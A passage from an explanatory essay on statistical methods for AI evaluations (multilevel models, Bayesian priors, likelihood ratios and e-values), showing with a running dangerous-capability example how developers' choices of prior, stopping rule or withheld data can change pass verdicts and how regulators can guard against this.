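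A *multilevel model* does this for every task or question at once and estimates the spread from the same results. For a benchmark, the core of the model is an equation for the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ the question's difficulty. The left side is the *log-odds*, which can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives each question a second property, its *discrimination*, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. On a question with a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an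 88% chance of answering correctly.

The model becomes multilevel when the analyst also treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve:

$$b_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ controls the pooling. If it is small, the questions are similar in difficulty, and the model pulls each difficulty estimate strongly towards the average. If it is large, each estimate stays close to the one based on that question's answers alone.

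Analysts can add variance terms for anything else that differs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a model with ten such terms to a leaderboard of nine agent benchmarks. Some of them cover *scaffolds*, the supporting software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. In plain terms, the main kinds of variation are these:

| Source of variation | What a large value means | What averages it out |
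|---|---|---|
| Questions or tasks | Some are much harder than others | More questions |
| Model and question together | Different models find different questions hard | More questions |
| Runs | One model gives different answers to the same question | More runs |
| Model and benchmark together | The ranking changes from benchmark to benchmark | More benchmarks |
| Model and scaffold together | A model does well only with some supporting software | More scaffolds |

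Ignoring one of these levels can reverse a safety verdict. Suppose a model either always or never succeeds at a given dangerous task, and the evaluators want to know whether it can do more than 10% of such tasks. Thirty failures at one task then count as a single observation. With a uniform prior on the share of tasks the model can do, the probability that the share exceeds 10% is $0.9^2$, or 81%. The 3.8% in the running example applies only to one task.

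### The same structure with and without a prior

Keller and colleagues fit models of this type but put no Bayesian prior on the outermost quantities, and call them *generalized linear mixed models*. They used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared the mixed model with two simpler methods: the simple average with its ordinary standard error, and a method they call regression-free, which also averages the scores but makes proper use of repeated runs on each question.

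On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the mixed model. For benchmark accuracy, where NIST compares only the first two methods, the simple average gave much wider intervals than it should have, because it treats differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. In the example from the first section, it would report 78% plus or minus 8 points for a benchmark accuracy that is exactly 78%.

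The mixed model therefore makes the estimates more precise without changing them much, but it requires extra assumptions. NIST says that the gain applies when the model is "well specified". Simulations are needed to establish whether the narrower intervals still contain the true value often enough.

The mixed model also shows patterns that are lost in an average. Models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while its answers to the same logic question varied more from run to run. More runs would therefore help on the logic task, while the table task needs more questions. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

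*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian version of this model, developed at AISI. It models the same log-odds with the same layers of questions, subject areas and models, but the analyst also sets priors on the overall average and the variance terms. The result is a posterior distribution, summarised by credible intervals instead of confidence intervals.

Luettgau and colleagues advertise reliable results with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but two of their three cases have thousands. The first compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all the answers would give about 78%, because there are more reasoning questions, while the multilevel model places overall performance midway between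 the two subjects. Luettgau and colleagues present this as a correction, but I would call it a different estimand, since the average weights every question equally and the model weights every subject equally.

The second case compares that model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. UK AISI's plain-language summary, *HiBayES*, acknowledges that the Bayesian analysis finds differences similar to those from conventional t-tests. The Bayesian analysis also gives a range for the size of each difference.

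Only the third case has small samples. Four models each attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, ten times. Most tasks produced either ten successes or ten failures. A standard statistical model assumes intermediate success rates are common, so Luettgau and colleagues let each task have its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Their model predicted the data better. It also showed that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but didn't help o1 on the hardest tasks.

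Ten results per task is few, but this analysis could pool information across 165 tasks and 11,650 results in total. It is good evidence that multilevel models can handle sparse data in each cell of a large table. It doesn't show that they can give reliable estimates for a single task attempted 30 times, where there are no other tasks to pool information from.

### What a Bayesian ranking gains

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose ranking models by the posterior average of their success rates instead of by Pass@k, a popular score that gives the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To compare the two methods, they ran models 80 times on each question in four sets of competition mathematics problems and treated the ranking after all 80 runs as correct. They then resampled the runs to see how many were needed before the ranking of 11 models matched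 the final one and stopped changing.

On the HMMT 2025 problems, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44.2 runs on average, compared with 69.5 for the best version of Pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking had not reliably settled after 80 runs.

Much of this advantage comes from averaging rather than from Bayesian inference. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The reference ranking is also the average over 80 runs, which favours a method that estimates that average. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which may be the quantity that matters for safety. An attacker who can try ten times against a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

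The Bayesian method adds to the average an estimate of uncertainty that doesn't rely on large samples. On AIME 2025, 20 models fell into only 11 distinct ranks when those that could not be distinguished at the 95% level were allowed to tie. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs, they were ranked correctly 83.7% of the time, and it took about 199 runs to reach roughly 95%.

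They also simulated using an older model's results as the prior for its successor. A few earlier runs made the ranking more accurate when the new model had few runs of its own. With as many as 16 earlier runs, the prior helped at first but then slowed the ranking's improvement as new results came in. The simulated new models were only modest variations on the old ones, so a real change of generation could make the problem worse.

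### The case for accepting these methods

The most practical argument for Bayesian methods, that they handle small samples, is a reason to reject the large-sample formula but not to prefer Bayesian methods. With no successes in 30 attempts, Miller's standard error is $\sqrt{0 \times 1/30}$, or zero, and the usual interval shrinks to a single point. The beta calculation works for any number of attempts, but so do exact confidence limits.

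Nested data are a better reason to use Bayesian methods. A multilevel model can represent runs within questions, questions within subjects and several scaffolds in one analysis, so the evaluator doesn't have to average over any of them. But NIST's version does this without a prior on the outermost layer, so a gatekeeper who distrusts priors can still accept multilevel analysis.

Bayesian analysis has the distinctive benefits of giving direct probabilities, such as the 3.8% chance that the model exceeds the limit, and using earlier evidence, which can save money. Luettgau and colleagues note that one agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. In *HSPR*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use earlier agents' results to estimate a new software agent's score on a whole benchmark from 5% to 20% of its tasks, and the errors shrink as that share grows. They caution that the new agent can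 get different results on two tasks even when the earlier agents' results on both were identical.

### Assumptions that are hard to see

A multilevel model produces estimates even where the data cannot support them. If evaluators test one group of AI models only with one scaffold, and a second group only with another, the results cannot show whether the models or the scaffolds explain the difference between the groups. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that priors can produce an estimate in such cases but cannot supply the missing evidence. It recommends checking and reporting which parts of the data are connected.

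Partial pooling is also risky when the danger comes from unusually high success on a single task. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts at one task, and its success rates on other tasks again follow Beta(2, 8). The pooled estimate is 5/15, or 33%, well below the observed 60%. This usually improves predictions of average performance, since an extreme result from five attempts is often partly luck. An evaluator looking for a task at which the model is unexpectedly capable should report the unpooled figure too.

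The priors inside a multilevel model are harder to judge than a single beta curve. In the first *HiBayES* case, the prior for the overall average is centred on 50%, with 95% of its weight between about 12% and 88%. This is harmless for an ordinary benchmark with thousands of answers, but used on its own in the running example, it would leave about a 30% probability that the rate exceeds 10%, and the model would fail badly. The same case uses a prior under which differences between subjects are typically around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. The thousands of answers outweighed this prior, but with ten answers per subject it would have pulled the two estimates close together. Luettgau and colleagues describe these priors as mildly informative, but few readers would notice that this description depends on how much data there is.

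I also think one of their rules for interpreting the output is wrong. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, so its interval runs from 57% to 63%. Another gets five of ten right, and with a uniform prior its interval runs from 23% to 77%. Under the rule the two are equivalent, although the second model's true accuracy could easily be 35%. A developer could use the rule to claim that a new model is equivalent to a safe predecessor after hardly testing the new one. A sound test of equivalence would estimate the probability that the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

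Computation is a lesser worry. Winkler and colleagues did their beta calculations in a spreadsheet, and Hariri and colleagues give exact formulas. Larger multilevel models require simulation. By default, *HiBayES* runs four separate random searches of the possible parameter values, discards the first 2,000 steps of each, keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000, and checks that the four agree. Agreement shows that the computer has found the posterior, but not that the model behind it is right. Checking the model requires other tests, such as generating artificial data from the priors to see whether the data look plausible.

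The documentation for UK AISI's *HiBayES* software describes tools for keeping the data, code, fitted models and diagnostics together under version control, so that outsiders can rerun the whole analysis instead of having to trust whoever ran it. It also says the package is meant for use after the analyst has explored the data and proposed candidate models. That is reasonable for research, but for a release decision the statistical model should be fixed in advance as part of the protocol.

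Readers can get simple methods wrong too. Browne and Eddings (2002), in *Letters to the Editor*, responded separately to the article by Winkler and colleagues. Browne complained that few people outside statistics know the exact formula for an upper limit when no events have been observed, but he misstated the formula, as the reply pointed out.

### Taking the prior out of the developer's hands

The usual defence of subjective priors is that they are at least explicit. Luettgau and colleagues argue that readers can criticise a stated prior, whereas other methods contain unstated assumptions. This is true, and it would be enough for a journal, whose readers can substitute their own prior, but a regulator judging a developer's own analysis needs more protection. Hariri and colleagues list cherry-picked priors as a possible misuse of their method, and ask analysts to document any prior they choose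 and report the credible intervals.

One protection is a *sceptical prior*, which assumes that the model is dangerous unless the data show otherwise. Beta(2, 8) is such a prior, and it requires nine more clean attempts than the uniform prior. The extra attempts are a small burden for an automated task, though perhaps not for one that takes an expert team a week.

However, a cautious estimate of one quantity can lead to a reckless estimate of another. Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Casey, a daughter of one of them, who was the first newborn to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. The cautious upper limit from the Rule of Three made a false alarm look more likely and put that chance at 1.8%, while the average of their own posterior put it at 5.3%.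 An evaluator who deliberately overstated the false-alarm rate of a system for detecting dangerous behaviour would dismiss real alarms in the same way. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole posterior candidly and apply caution when making the decision. A regulator can do this by keeping a realistic prior and lowering the 5% threshold.

Someone other than the developer can also set the prior. Drug regulators attach conditions to priors, and an AI regulator could publish a prior for each class of dangerous task before any developer applies. It could base each prior on how earlier models performed in tests it had observed. A developer could still argue for a more favourable prior, but would have to submit the logs from earlier tests and persuade someone with no stake in the result.

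A sensitivity analysis helps whoever makes the choice. In their reply to Eddings, who wanted to report only the likelihood, Winkler and colleagues say that analysts should commit to a prior and then show how other reasonable priors would change the conclusion and the decision. In the table of five priors above, the verdict after 30 failures depends on which prior is used. After 300 failures in a row, the model would pass under all five.

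Engineers who assess safety-critical software have taken this idea further. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify. They ask the assessor for one partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its engineering goal. They then use the prior that makes the system look worst among all those that fit this belief.

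Their example is self-driving cars. A conventional analysis requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The worst-case prior requires 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. The worst-case method can therefore require less testing than the conventional one, but only when someone can defend a strong prior belief.

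We can apply the method to the running example. Let $c$ be the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the true success rate is at most 1%. The worst prior puts this probability at exactly 1% and the rest just above the 10% limit. After 30 failures, the probability that the model is within the limit is at least

$$\frac{0.99^{30}\,c}{0.99^{30}\,c + 0.9^{30}(1-c)}.$$

This reaches 95% when $c$ is about 52%, so the model passes only if the assessor was already at least that confident that it almost never succeeds. A regulator can usefully debate whether the evidence from other tests justifies 52%, but would find it harder to debate the shape of a beta curve.

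Zhao and colleagues also consider a new model that is probably no worse than the old one, which is how developers often describe an update. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the old model's failure rate is at most 1%, and 90% confident that the new model's rate is no higher than the old one's. After the new model passes 30 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability that its rate exceeds the limit is 1.4%. Adding 100 failure-free tests of the old model raises this to 1.9%. The old model's clean record makes it more plausible that its rate is practically zero, and in the worst case this is true only of the old model. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out similar worst cases for the probability that software will run without failing in future.

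A gatekeeper can test any Bayesian rule by its error rates, just as it would test a p-value. The uniform prior gives the same pass mark as the fixed test (no successes in 30 attempts), and so the same 4% chance of passing a model at the limit. With the developer's Beta(1, 101), a model at the limit passes 99% of the time, and a model at twice the limit passes 76% of the time. With Beta(2, 8), no model can pass in 30 attempts, even one that can never do the task. These figures take seconds to compute and don't require the reader to have a view on priors. A regulator that accepts Bayesian analyses should ask for these error rates in the plan, before the first attempt.

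## Likelihood ratios, e-values and the freedom to stop early

The choice of prior can determine the conclusion of a Bayesian analysis, so one proposal is to leave priors out of published results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues for this in a dialogue between a Bayesian, a scientist and an undergraduate. His Bayesian wants researchers to publish their raw data with a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of the data under each hypothesis that a reader might consider. Readers can then apply their own priors. The Bayesian says a paper should never state a posterior, because the experimenters cannot know all the other relevant evidence, and someone may publish more of it later.

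Likelihood ratios are easy to combine. If one experiment favours hypothesis A over B by 4 to 1 and an independent experiment favours it by 9 to 1, together they favour it by 36 to 1. P-values cannot be multiplied in this way. Likelihood functions also make some disagreements between studies easier to see. Two studies can both reject "no effect" while finding effects of very different sizes, and in Yudkowsky's view the second has failed to replicate the first.

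The proposal rests on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about the hypotheses is in the likelihood function. The statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from two principles that many of his colleagues already accepted. Roughly, the first is that analysts may ignore details of the data that have no bearing on the hypotheses, and the second is that they may ignore experiments they might have run but did not. Statisticians still dispute the derivation. In the 1990s Richard Royall defended a more modest position, which distinguishes what the data show from what to believe and what to do, and uses a likelihood ratio to measure only what the data show.

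### Five passes and a failure

Suppose a model passes five tests and fails the sixth, and the evaluators want to know whether its true pass rate is above 50%. If they planned to run six tests, the one-sided p-value is the chance that a model with a 50% pass rate would pass at least five of them, which is 7 in 64, or 0.11. If they planned to stop at the first failure, the p-value is the chance that such a model would pass its first five tests, which is 1 in 32, or 0.03. At the usual 5% threshold, the same six results are significant only under the second plan.

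A model with a 75% pass rate produces this exact sequence with probability $0.75^5 \times 0.25$, or 5.9%. For a model with a 50% rate, the probability is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.8 in favour of 75%, whichever plan the evaluators had.

The two plans give different probabilities to many sequences, but the same probability to the one that occurred. *Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, a blog post, began as an attempt to refute the example because the plan affects which results the evaluators can see, but its author found that the probabilities matched while working through the algebra. A commenter adds that reporting only the count, five passes out of six, makes the data six times as probable under every hypothesis, because the failure could have come in any of six places, and that this factor cancels in the ratio.

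The scientist in Yudkowsky's dialogue has a reasonable defence of the p-value. Its purpose is to set up a test that rarely raises a false alarm, and the rate of false alarms depends on when the experimenters would have stopped. The likelihoods are enough for a reader who wants to weigh these six results, but a regulator that wants to know how many unsafe models its procedure will approve also needs to know the stopping plan.

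### The running example as a likelihood ratio

A model with a true success rate of 1% fails 30 times in a row with probability $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, compared with 4.2% for a model at the 10% limit. The 30 failures therefore favour 1% over 10% by about 17 to 1. This holds whether the evaluators planned 30 attempts or stopped when their money ran out. But 1% is only one of the rates that would be acceptable:

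| Rate compared with 10% | Probability of 30 failures | Likelihood ratio against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23.6 |
| 1% | 74% | 17.4 |
| 2% | 55% | 12.9 |
| 5% | 21% | 5.1 |
| 9% | 6% | 1.4 |

The result is good evidence that the model is not at the limit when the alternative is that it almost never succeeds, but it hardly distinguishes a model at the limit from one just below it.

Royall suggested treating a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong, so 17 falls between the two. Given a ratio of 17, a reader who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the 10% rate a probability of about 5%, and one who thought 10% four times as likely as 1% should give it 19%. There is no pass mark for the ratio. One success in the 30 attempts would mean failing the fixed test, but it would still favour 1% over 10%, by 1.6 to 1.

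A regulator does need a pass mark, and Kaur derives one from how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the evidence for safety should be at least 100 to 1. Favouring a 1% rate over a 10% rate that strongly takes 49 failures in a row. This brings back a prior, as Yudkowsky's scientist complains. The Bayesian replies that anyone who decides how many significant studies are enough makes the same kind of judgement without stating it.

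Kaur also shows how much the ratio depends on the quality of the test. If a team of skilled attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of safety. If the team would succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. To estimate the 90%, evaluators need to try the same attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the attack's success rate on them. In the running example, 17 to 1 is correct only if a model truly at the limit would have succeeded 10% of the time on the test.

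### Whether anyone can game a likelihood

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that likelihood functions have no equivalent of p-hacking. His Bayesian bases this on a theorem about a hypothesis $H$ and a possible piece of evidence $e$:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid e)\,P(e) + P(H \mid \text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e).$$

A Bayesian reader's probability for a hypothesis before an experiment equals the average of the probabilities the reader expects to hold after it. No stopping rule can therefore predictably raise or lower that probability on average.

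To test the claim, the scientist proposes that an experimenter toss a fair coin up to 300 times, hoping that at some point the record will favour a 55% bias towards heads by 20 to 1. In the dialogue's simulation, this happens in 1.4% of runs. An experimenter who instead checks the p-value after every toss from the 30th to the 300th finds a significant bias in about 21% of runs, or about 25% if the checks start earlier. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with no limit on the number of tosses, the p-value is certain to cross the significance threshold eventually.

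A developer in the running example could exploit the same weakness on a small scale. If the model succeeds once in 30 attempts, the developer extends the test to 46 attempts, for which the ordinary test allows one success. After a second success, the developer extends it to 61, for which the test allows two. Each test would have an error rate below 5% if the developer had planned only that one, but using them in sequence passes a model at the limit 8.7% of the time.

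So the reputation of likelihoods on stopping rules is justified, but it doesn't extend to other kinds of gaming. A critic discusses several of these in the comments under the blog post.

A theorem about averages does not protect a regulator that uses a threshold. The critic compares the situation to a casino where every bet is fair. Gamblers can't expect to make money there, but one who needs to multiply a stake by ten can do so 10% of the time by risking the whole stake. A company that needs to reach a fixed likelihood ratio can design its experiment in the same way. Another commenter replies that only the observed ratio matters, and that a high one should move a reader who has all the data, whatever the company's motives. That reply works for someone assessing a single result, but the critic's concern applies to a regulator with many applicants, which also has to consider how often a bad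 one will pass by chance.

The 1.4% also depends on the experimenter naming the 55% bias in advance. According to the critic, if the experimenter can pick the bias after seeing the tosses, a sequence with a p-value of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 100 to 1 for some bias. The critic is right that such an experimenter could eventually reach any ratio, though this can take more tosses than anyone could make. In a more extreme case from Yudkowsky's dialogue, someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, and the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence beats the hypothesis that it is fair by a million to one. He answers that such a specific hypothesis deserves a tiny prior, and the critic's opponent makes the same point about a bias chosen to fit the tosses. That is a good answer, but it relies on the reader's prior for protection. A published ratio doesn't protect readers unless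 they know when the authors chose the hypotheses.

Missing data do more damage. If someone tosses ten coins and shows only the heads, no analysis can make up for the missing tails. Suppose a developer runs 20 batches on a model whose true success rate is at the 10% limit, as in the earlier example, and publishes only a batch with no successes. The developer can present that batch as 17-to-1 evidence for a rate of 1% over 10%. The full 600 attempts would typically include about 60 successes and favour 10% by more than $10^{37}$ to 1.

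The commenters disagree over whether this counts against Yudkowsky. One says that withholding results is a form of lying, which Yudkowsky excluded. The critic answers that by this standard nobody can hack a p-value either, and that the person who suppresses a study is often not the person who publishes the others. The dialogue makes an exception for omitted data in one place, but a few lines later it gives outright lying as the only exception. The critic's practical point holds either way.

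Likelihoods can also come from the wrong model of the data. The 17 to 1 ratio assumes 30 independent attempts with a constant success rate. Kaur warns that an expert who adapts each probe to the result of the last has run one trial, even after a hundred probes. If the 30 attempts were one such campaign, and the 1% and 10% success rates described whole campaigns, the ratio would be 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky notes that a bad model can be detected when the data turn out much less probable than even the best hypothesis predicts. Thirty straight failures would pass that check, because a success rate of 0% predicts them perfectly whether the attempts were independent or nearly identical.

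### Why a fair bet rarely reaches twenty

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. The running example shows how such a bet works:

1. A gambler who doubts that the model's success rate is 10% starts with $1 and bets on a rate of 1%.
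2. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$. Each success multiplies it by $0.01/0.10 = 0.1$. After any number of attempts, the gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio for 1% over 10%.
3. If the rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is $0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the game is fair.
4. In a fair game with a maximum number of rounds, the gambler cannot raise the average payout above $1 by choosing when to leave. Suppose the gambler leaves on reaching $20, or at the last round if that never happens.
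5. Let $P$ be the probability of reaching $20. The gambler then leaves with at least $20 with probability $P$, and with at least nothing otherwise, so the average payout is at least $20P$. But the average is $1, which gives

$$20P \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad P \le \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The bound is the same for every maximum number of rounds, so it holds however long the game goes on, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. Evaluators can therefore check the ratio after each attempt and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model at the limit.

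The bound is slightly pessimistic because the last step ignores that some winners leave with more than $20 and that players who never reach $20 may still have money. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact formula, which includes a term for the value left in runs that never reached the boundary. In the running example the bound is nearly exact, since a model at the limit reaches 20 within 107 attempts about 4.7% of the time. In the coin simulation, the theorem guarantees a rate of at most 5%, and the observed rate was 1.4%.

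### Which likelihood ratios qualify

For a single hypothesis, the proof that a likelihood ratio is an e-value takes one line. If the data $x$ have probability $p_0(x)$ under the hypothesis being tested and $p_1(x)$ under the alternative, the average ratio is

$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_x p_1(x) = 1.$$

The proof requires a $p_1$ that does not depend on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt and afterwards picks whichever rate from 0% to 10% fits best. A failure gives a ratio of 1.11, for a rate of 0%, and a success gives 1, for a rate of 10%. If the true rate is 10%, the average ratio is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value, as the critic complained. The excess grows with more attempts. An evaluator may still use the attempts so far to choose $p_1$ for the next one.

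Ramdas and Wang also stress that the method works without a stopping plan only if the data include every result from the beginning. It fails if someone has removed the first few results or reported only the best of several batches.

A *composite* hypothesis covers several possibilities, and most hypotheses in evaluation are composite. A regulator wants to rule out every rate of 10% or more, not just exactly 10%. At a true rate $p$, the average multiplier in the gambler's game is $1.1 - p$, which is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at least 10%, so the same bet tests the whole range.

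A valid e-value is harder to construct for a hypothesis such as "the model's average accuracy on this benchmark is 70%", which covers countless patterns of strength and weakness across the questions. The e-value must average at most 1 under all of them. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) study a method that finds which of these patterns is hardest to tell apart from the pattern the evaluator expects, and uses the likelihood under that pattern as the denominator. If the evaluator's expectations are exactly right, no other valid e-value grows faster on average.

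The alternative can also be composite. An evaluator with no particular rate in mind can split the dollar evenly over all rates from 0% to 10%. After 30 failures in a row, this bet is worth 7.3, compared with 17.4 for the bet on 1%, and it reaches 20 after 43.

The even split is effectively a prior, but a poor choice of weights only slows the test down. The 5% limit on false passes holds for any weights fixed in advance. This is an advantage over the Bayesian rule in the previous section, where a developer's favourable prior could pass an unsafe model almost every time.

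These numbers may not measure evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), a history of the subject, accepts that e-values solve the problem of sampling until a result is significant. But it doubts that this makes them measures of evidence, and holds that likelihood ratios don't settle the question either. The running example supports this doubt somewhat, because the same 30 failures give values of 23.6, 17.4 or 7.3 depending on the bet. The guaranteed error rate matters more to a gatekeeper than whether the numbers measure evidence.

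### The price of stopping early

The freedom to stop usually costs some statistical power. The table compares the fixed test with the bet on 1%:

| Successes so far | Attempts needed if fixed in advance | Attempts needed for the bet on 1% to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 |
| 1 | 46 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 |

An evaluator with a strict limit of 30 attempts should not use the bet on 1%, because even a perfect record brings it only to 17.4, which is too low to pass. With a limit of 46, the bet passes a model with a true rate of 1% about 72% of the time, compared with 92% for a fixed test of the same length. With a limit of 57, it passes that model 91% of the time. Most of those passes come at attempt 32, so the test takes about 39 attempts on average, fewer than the fixed test's 46. Evaluators who can run as many as 57 attempts when needed may therefore save money by using the sequential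 test.

A bet on a rate of 0% reaches 20 after 29 failures, the same number the fixed test needs, but a single success reduces it to zero permanently. Ramdas and Wang show that any fixed test corresponds to such an all-or-nothing bet. They prefer bets that grow fastest on average over many rounds, which never risk everything. They warn that users who judge these bets by the ordinary standard of power may be disappointed.

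In the running example, the verdict depends on the bet. If the evaluators bet on 0%, the model passes. If they bet on 1%, it has not passed yet, but they may run two more attempts, which a fixed test would not allow. Without a record of the bet, a sceptical regulator could fairly suspect that the developer chose 0% after seeing clean results. Evaluators who use e-values therefore still need to fix the bet in advance, even though they don't need to fix the number of attempts.

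Cruder methods of allowing early stopping can produce much wider intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) covers experiments on the internal workings of models, where researchers often check results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions. It uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. One simple version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 interventions, its interval extends 9.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for an interval whose sample size was fixed in advance.

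### E-values in AI evaluation

AI researchers have taken up these methods quickly in 2026, mostly because evaluations are expensive and people look at the results as they come in. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to decide when a game-playing agent has played enough hands. Hsu and Shekhar use them to score a new model on part of a benchmark, choosing questions based on earlier models' results, though picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

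*agent-risk* (2026) comes closest to the running example, with a test for whether a modified agent's rate of harmful behaviour is below a limit. The test certifies the agent if the evidence reaches a boundary like the gambler's $20, and stops without certifying it if the evidence falls to a lower boundary. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the method in reverse, monitoring agents already in use for evidence that their rate of safety incidents is too high. The evaluator registers an acceptable rate and spreads a bet evenly over a grid of higher rates. If the bet wins enough, the agent loses its approval. As long as the agent's incident rate never exceeds the registered one, the chance of wrongly withdrawing approval stays below the chosen level, even if one incident makes another more or less likely within that limit.

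E-values suit leaderboards, which operators update repeatedly. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models 20 times each on several benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 in 9 cases. Their e-value method settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two runs, while the best competing method with the same guarantee needed six. These claims concern only benchmark accuracy.

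In their simulations, three ordinary methods, applied after every run, produced false claims far more often than the intended 5%. So did an earlier e-value method in some settings, because it treated questions as independent draws from one population. It failed when two models had different strengths that cancelled out on average, and when several questions belonged to one conversation. Gao and colleagues fix this by grouping related questions into blocks and betting on each block in proportion to its size. They caution that nobody can verify independence from a table of scores. For instance, runs with different random seeds may still share a cache.

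Zhou and colleagues apply e-values to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. The auditor bets that the system's accuracy is below a set threshold on some subgroup making up at least 5% of cases. In one trial, they audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The most effective bets adjusted to the failure rate observed so far and allowed for an initial search period. In simulations on science questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions.

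Clearing a system is harder than finding a fault in it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, no test that permits early stopping can pass a sound system more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a weak spot by continuing. An audit can therefore end early if it proves a failure, but it cannot prove a system sound early, and someone still has to decide how long the search must last. A system that passes the full search has passed only that auditor's search. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a real weakness.

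## How far the choice of analysis changes the conclusion

The 30 failures in the running example pass or fail depending on the prior or the bet, but the example is invented and has very little data. Real datasets give analysts many more decisions. Researchers have measured the effect of those decisions by giving the same data to many analysts and comparing their answers.

### Many teams, one dataset

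In the best-known of these projects, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). A count like this can exaggerate the disagreement, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can get p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, and only the first counts as significant. But when 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy for Breznau and colleagues (2022), they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

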